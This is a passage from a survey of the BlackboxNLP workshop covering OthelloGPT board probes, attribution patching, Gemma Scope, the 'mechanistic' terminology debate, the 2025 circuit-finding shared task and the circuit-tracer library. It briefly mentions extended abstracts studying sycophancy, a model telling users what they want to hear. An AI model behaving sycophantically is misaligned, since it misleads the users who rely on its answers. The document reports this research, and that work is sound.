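Here *x* is the vector of activations, *p* is the direction and α sets the size of the edit. If the network uses its representation of the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the researchers counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. For erasing a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations using the gradient of a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 and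 0.11 errors on the same two tests.

This is much stronger evidence than the 2018 experiment could provide, partly because Othello has an exact right answer for every position. A linear representation is also easier to trace to its source. The activations at any layer are the sum of earlier components' outputs, so a researcher can work out how much each component contributed to "mine" or "empty". Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads pass on information about which squares players have already used. A probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate just before those heads and 98.9% accurate just after.

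The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board, which should not happen if it always works out the moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues suspected that it uses a simpler method late in the game, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves anyway. But editing the board representation still changed its predictions in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so they proposed that several circuits (small parts of a network that each account for its behaviour on a particular task) operate side by side.

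The finding that the network represents the board linearly has held up for Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports later work that found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. This does not establish that language models store facts about the world in the same way, and Nanda and colleagues themselves described the general hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions, as controversial.

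### A faster search for circuits

Researchers had found the first circuits in language models largely by hand, using activation patching. In this method, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one that should lead to a different answer, and save the activations from both runs. Then they run the clean prompt again with one activation replaced by its corrupted counterpart, and measure how much the answer changes. A large change means that this part of the model matters for the task.

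Conmy and colleagues had automated the search in 2023, but their method still tested connections one after another. Even GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019, has tens of thousands of them. At the Miami workshop, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with an estimate:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupt}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_e L$$

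*L* measures the model's performance on the task, and *e* is the activation that passes along one connection, or edge. The formula assumes that *L* changes in proportion to the change in *e*, so the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, can be used to estimate the effect of replacing *e* entirely. However many edges there are, the search takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients. The researchers then remove the edges with the smallest estimated effects, and the remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

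Syed and colleagues' method recovered known circuits better than any earlier method, on average across their tasks. They measured this by the area under a curve that plots the correct edges a method finds against the wrong ones it includes, as the cut-off varies. Surprisingly, their rough estimate did better than methods that run the actual replacement. However, the result depends on treating the known circuits as the right answer, and those may be incomplete.

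The estimate can also be wrong, because replacing an activation is not a tiny change. Bastings and Filippova described a similar weakness in simple gradient methods in 2020. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) covers how to diagnose such failures and proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. Researchers can use the fast estimate to pick out promising edges and then test those with real patching.

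### Gemma Scope

The circuits in the last section are made of a model's own components, and these can be hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition: a model may represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector of activations *x* as a much longer list of features *c*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

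$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dc + b'$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the matrices *M* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *b′* to make the copy close to the original while keeping few features active. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing that a person can recognise.

Most researchers outside companies could not train such autoencoders for every layer of a large model because of the expense. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a set for Gemma 2, Google's family of openly available language models. The set covers every layer and sub-layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and selected layers of the one with 27 billion. The autoencoders use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that also sets positive values to zero if they fall below a learned threshold. Most are for the base models, but the team added some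 for the version of the 9-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, so that researchers could compare it with the base version. They also published quality scores for each autoencoder, a tutorial and an interactive demonstration.

Like diagNNose in 2020, Gemma Scope contributed tools more than findings. Google later released a successor for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). The successor adds transcoders, related networks that help researchers trace how features connect to a model's behaviour.

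### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argued in Miami that the field was using one word in four ways:

- The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and output, at the level of its internal representations.
- The broad technical meaning is any research that describes a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural meaning is any work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method.
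- The broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research on AI, and on language models in particular.

The technical definitions do not separate the two communities. *Under the Hood*, the best paper in Brussels, meets the narrow one because it used causal interventions on a network's activations, and it appeared two years before anyone publicly used the term. *What Does BERT Look At?* meets only the broad definition because its tests of grammar were correlational. A sparse autoencoder also meets only the broad definition until someone tests whether changing its features changes the model's behaviour. Some researchers want an even stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out that this would exclude induction heads, which are only part of such a path.

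Saphra and Wiegreffe traced the confusion over the term "mechanistic interpretability" to its history. Chris Olah coined it in 2020, while studying image models at OpenAI, to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. Most interpretability research on images used saliency methods at the time, but many researchers had begun to distrust them. When Olah's group and others moved to language models in 2021, researchers in that field had already been studying attention heads, neurons and internal representations for years. The newcomers, many of whom came from AI safety, mostly did not engage with that work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argued that the newcomers often reinvented its methods and repeated its debates, including the one over whether models use the information that probes find.

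Saphra and Wiegreffe had both helped organise the 2022 edition, which invited Olsson. In the slides for their Miami talk, they wrote that members of the mechanistic community rarely came to BlackboxNLP "despite outreach". They gave no attendance figures, and the workshop's programme over the three years had three prominent exceptions: Olsson's keynote, the Othello paper and *Gemma Scope*, of which Neel Nanda was also an author. Three cases in three years are still compatible with "rarely".

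Saphra and Wiegreffe wanted researchers to be precise about their methods, above all about whether a claim is causal, but they did not ask anyone to give up the word "mechanistic". They observed that money and attention now gave NLP researchers a reason to adopt it, and one of their last slides was titled "We are all mechanistic now". They also credited the newer community with bringing excitement, opportunities and findings to the field.

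*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives more of the other side's case in the clash. Defenders of mechanistic interpretability held that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour than the established methods did. The Othello work gives this claim some support. Li and colleagues had already shown that the network used its representation of the board, but the linear version let Nanda and colleagues trace part of it to particular attention heads. Unlike Saphra and Wiegreffe, the survey describes the "mechanistic interpretability" label as not yet widely adopted in academia, though BlackboxNLP had included it in its list of topics since 2023.

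## Suzhou in 2025: the most submissions on record and a shared task on circuits

The eighth edition took place on 9 November 2025 in Suzhou, China, again at EMNLP. An early version of the workshop's website (BlackboxNLP, 2025) gave the date as 10 November, but the proceedings and the recordings at Underline (2025) give the 9th. Belinkov, Chen, Kim, Mohebbi and Mueller stayed on as organisers from the Miami edition. Jumelet left, and Dana Arad of the Technion and Gabriele Sarti of the University of Groningen joined.

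The programme in the proceedings ran from 9:00 to 17:20 (BlackboxNLP, 2025). Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Verna Dankers of McGill University gave the keynotes. Zhang's announced topic was whether interpretability could help deep learning past the limits of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more data and computing power. The proceedings list no title for Dankers's talk.

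Three papers were presented as talks, fewer than in any edition from 2018 to 2023. They covered language dominance in multilingual models, reasoning about norms, and the Circuit-Tracer software library. All papers, including these three, appeared in both poster sessions, one before lunch and one at the end of the day. A 45-minute panel took place between the poster sessions, presumably the "shared task roundtable" announced in the preface. Authors could present in person or online, but the timetable has no separate online session like those of 2022.

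### More submissions, but not more papers

BlackboxNLP received 99 submissions in 2025, 30% more than the previous highest known total of 76, reached in both 2018 and 2022. The totals for 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2024 are unknown, and one of them may have been closer to 99.

The organisers accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three shared-task papers, or 58% of the record number of submissions, down from 70% in 2023. Including the organisers' report on the shared task, the proceedings contain 32 papers, three fewer than in 2024 and eleven fewer than in 2021. The programme lists no Findings posters, so it had 58 pieces of work in all, fewer than in Singapore or Abu Dhabi.

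The preface lists 15 topics, starting with mechanistic interpretability. Four are new since 2023: techniques for steering a model's output, the reasoning processes of large language models, their memorisation of training data, and their failures. The order probably means little, since the 2026 call for papers puts mechanistic interpretability tenth.

Thirteen of the 28 full papers name large language models in their titles, and the only one to mention BERT compares it with them. None of the 32 printed titles contains "probing", which was still common in 2022. Five contain "circuit", up from none in 2023, but four of those are from shared task papers. Takahashi and colleagues studied the side effects of ROME-style edits to a model's stored facts, and three extended abstracts were about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

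### A common test for circuits

The shared task, which the founders had wanted since Brussels, used an existing benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). *MIB* was meant to replace the assortment of tests researchers used to compare their methods. Mueller, Arad and Belinkov's Technion group helped create the benchmark and also helped run the workshop.

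The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, entrants look for the parts of a model that carry out a task. In the causal-variable track, they look for the place where a model stores one particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Both tracks use four tasks:

- Completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification.
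- Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the colour stated in the prompt.
- Answering multiple-choice science questions from school tests.

Each example comes with a fixed counterfactual, the equivalent of the corrupted prompt in activation patching. An entry in the circuit track gives every connection in the model an importance score. The evaluators keep the highest-scoring connections up to a set fraction *k* of the model, and give everything outside this circuit the activations from the counterfactual prompt. Then they measure *m*, the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the counterfactual's answer. The faithfulness *f* of a circuit *C* compares this gap with the gap for the full model *N* and for an empty circuit ∅, in which every activation comes from the counterfactual:

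$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model puts "Mary" 4 points ahead of the counterfactual's answer, and the empty circuit puts it 4 points behind. A circuit that puts "Mary" 2 points ahead recovers 6 of the 8 points, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

The evaluators repeat this for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and combine the results into two scores:

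$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behaviour is from the full model's, and 0 is best. Circuits can score well on CPR but poorly on CMD because some parts of a model reduce its preference for the right answer, and a circuit without them may favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. If *f* were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be an excellent 1.5 and CMD a poor 0.5. One method can still do well on both because the evaluators build separate circuits for each metric. For CPR, they rank connections by how much each one helps, and for CMD, by the size of its effect in either direction.

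Circuits with less than a tenth of the model's connections are the ones a person is most likely to understand. They have little influence on the score because *k* runs evenly from 0 to 1 and they cover only a tenth of that range.

### Three teams look for circuits

The organisers published the details on 14 May and asked for results by 1 August. To be ranked, a team had to cover at least the three settings that need the least compute. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams, and three of the teams were in the circuit track.

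The baseline was a refinement of the attribution patching that Syed and colleagues had presented in Miami. It averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients do. The table gives CPR and then CMD on a private test set.

| | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen 2.5, indirect objects | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
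| Baseline | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| LMU Munich, combined methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Technion, better selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Politecnico di Milano, whole paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The Munich team had the best CPR in all three settings. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of four methods, on the theory that each is biased towards different parts of a model. Three were fast variants of attribution patching. The fourth was edge pruning, a slower method that learns through training which connections a model can do without, and the team started it from the fast methods' scores. Average CPR rose from 1.59 to 1.83, while average CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging only the three fast methods left CPR at 1.59, so the gain depended on edge pruning.

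The Technion team kept the baseline's scores but changed how it used them to choose connections. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the training data and filtered out connections that seemed helpful in some samples and harmful in others (9.1% of connections in GPT-2). They also reserved a share of each circuit for helpful connections, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer linear programming, which searches for the best complete set.

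On the public test sets, their chosen combinations beat step-by-step selection in four of six settings on each measure. The largest gain in CPR was from 2.27 to 2.51, and most gains were much smaller. The filter helped CPR most, improving it in all six settings on the validation data. Integer programming found sets with much higher total scores, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the importance scores themselves are now the weak point, which seems right, because maximising the total score helps little if the scores are a poor guide to faithfulness.

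Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from the input to the output. Ordinary patching of one connection also picks up effects that travel through other routes. Their method passes a change along a single path, recalculating the change at each component and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. There are too many paths to test them all, so the search works backwards from the output, extending only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. In GPT-2 it recovered 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the connections in the circuit researchers had found by hand. In Qwen 2.5, which has more layers, it did little better than random scores, and Brunello and colleagues suspected that the search had found too few connections.

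Arad and colleagues saw notable gains overall, but no clear winner. Their comparison slightly overstates the entries' gains, because its baseline scores match those that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test set, and most are slightly worse than the private ones above. The Technion entry does not improve on the private baseline in the three shared settings. Arad and colleagues also did not compare running times, which matters for an entry that adds a slow method to three fast ones.

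### Where a model carries the 1

In the causal-variable track, entrants start from a hypothesis about the steps a model follows, such as that it adds numbers digit by digit, with a variable for the carried 1. They then submit a function that converts a vector of activations to new coordinates, and name the coordinates that hold the variable.

Mueller and colleagues explain the test with 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47. The first sum carries a 1 and the second does not. In the hypothetical algorithm, taking the carry from the second sum and putting it into the first changes the answer from 42 to 32. The evaluators make the same swap in the network, replacing only the coordinates the entrant named. If the network also answers 32, the pair counts as a success. The score is the share of successes over all pairs of a base prompt *b* and a counterfactual *c*:

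$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \big[\,H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

*H* is the hypothetical algorithm with its variable *X*, *N* is the network with the named coordinates Π, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

The strongest baseline overall was distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations that maximises this score on training data. Sparse autoencoders, which the workshop had featured a year earlier, did worse than expected. For the position of the right answer when Gemma 2 answered multiple-choice questions, features from Gemma Scope scored 51% and the model's plain activations scored 63%. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the features were no better than ordinary neurons for this purpose.

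Hirlimann and colleagues were the only team in this track. They added a non-linear function to alignment search during training, and a second version also added a small neural network. The scores below are for Llama 3.1, averaged over its layers. The first three rows come from an extra task on facts about cities.

| Variable | Alignment search | With non-linear function | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
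| Continent of a city | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Language of a city | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| Position of the right choice | 77% | – | 81% |
| Letter of the right choice | 94% | – | 95% |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54% | 53% | – |

The gains on cities are large. However, Arad and colleagues warned that a flexible enough function can find a variable that the model does not have, which they noted is an old problem with probes that do the learning themselves. Nobody ran the control experiments that would rule this out, but the simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which slightly eases this concern.

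The four teams overlapped with each other and with the organisers. Most of Hirlimann's co-authors were also on the Munich circuit team, and their paper is not in the proceedings. Arad and Belinkov were on the Technion team while helping to run the task. Automatic scoring on hidden data limits the advantage an organiser could gain by competing, but a contest with so few outsiders is weak evidence of which methods are best. The leaderboard stayed open for later entries.

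### Circuit-Tracer

Most of the shared-task circuits consist of whole attention heads and layers. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for finding circuits made of features instead. Hanna and Piotrowski built the library as fellows at Anthropic, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey.

The library uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of copying the input. The user enters a prompt, and the library finds the active features and holds the model's attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of earlier features, so one backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on it. These effects form a graph from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word. The user prunes the graph, labels the features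 by looking at texts that activate them, and changes some of them to test the interpretation.

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this on Gemma 2 with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas, which suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their usual value. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is causal evidence for the intermediate step, though such large changes may push the model into states it would never reach by itself, a problem the benchmark's counterfactual swaps avoid.

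The library works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools, and people who don't program can use it through the website Neuronpedia. However, because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to one word over another. Transcoders are also imperfect copies, and what they miss goes into "error" nodes that nobody can interpret. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Hanna and colleagues did not know how to combine many of them into an account of a whole task.

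### Budapest, 2026

BlackboxNLP (2026) scheduled the ninth edition for 28 October 2026 at EMNLP in Budapest. Its main new feature was a Reproducibility Challenge for papers of up to six pages that repeat established interpretability results and test how far they hold. In the call for papers, the organizers cite findings that popular methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and that some results on BERT and GPT-2 may apply only to particular datasets or models. They ask for random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new models and data.
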